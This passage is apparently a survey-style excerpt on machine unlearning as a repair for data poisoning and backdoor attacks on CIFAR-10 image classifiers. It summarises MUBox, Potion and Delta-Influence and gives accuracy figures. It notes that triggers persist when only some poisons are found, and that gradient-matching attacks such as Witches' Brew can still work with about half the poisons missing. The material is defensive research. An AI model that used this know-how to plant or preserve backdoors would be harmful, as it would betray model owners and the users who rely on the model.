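An owner who discovers an attack late may want to repair the model rather than retrain it. Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. *MUBox* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 models trained with up to 5,000 mislabelled or backdoored images, assuming that the owner had identified all of them. The results varied widely with the attack and its settings. One method preserved accuracy when forgetting 2,500 mislabelled images but not when forgetting 5,000.

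Owners will rarely have a complete list of poisons. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) study backdoor attacks where the owner has found only some of the poisons. Retraining without the known poisons can fail, because the new model learns the same trigger from those still in the data. The paper's unlearning method instead tries to remove the trigger's effect from the trained model. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

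*Delta-Influence* (2024) includes Witches' Brew among the attacks it tries to unlearn. For targeted attacks, the model's owner first has to notice that the model has misclassified the target, which ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal. Finding only some of the poisons may not be enough, since gradient matching can still work with about half of them missing.
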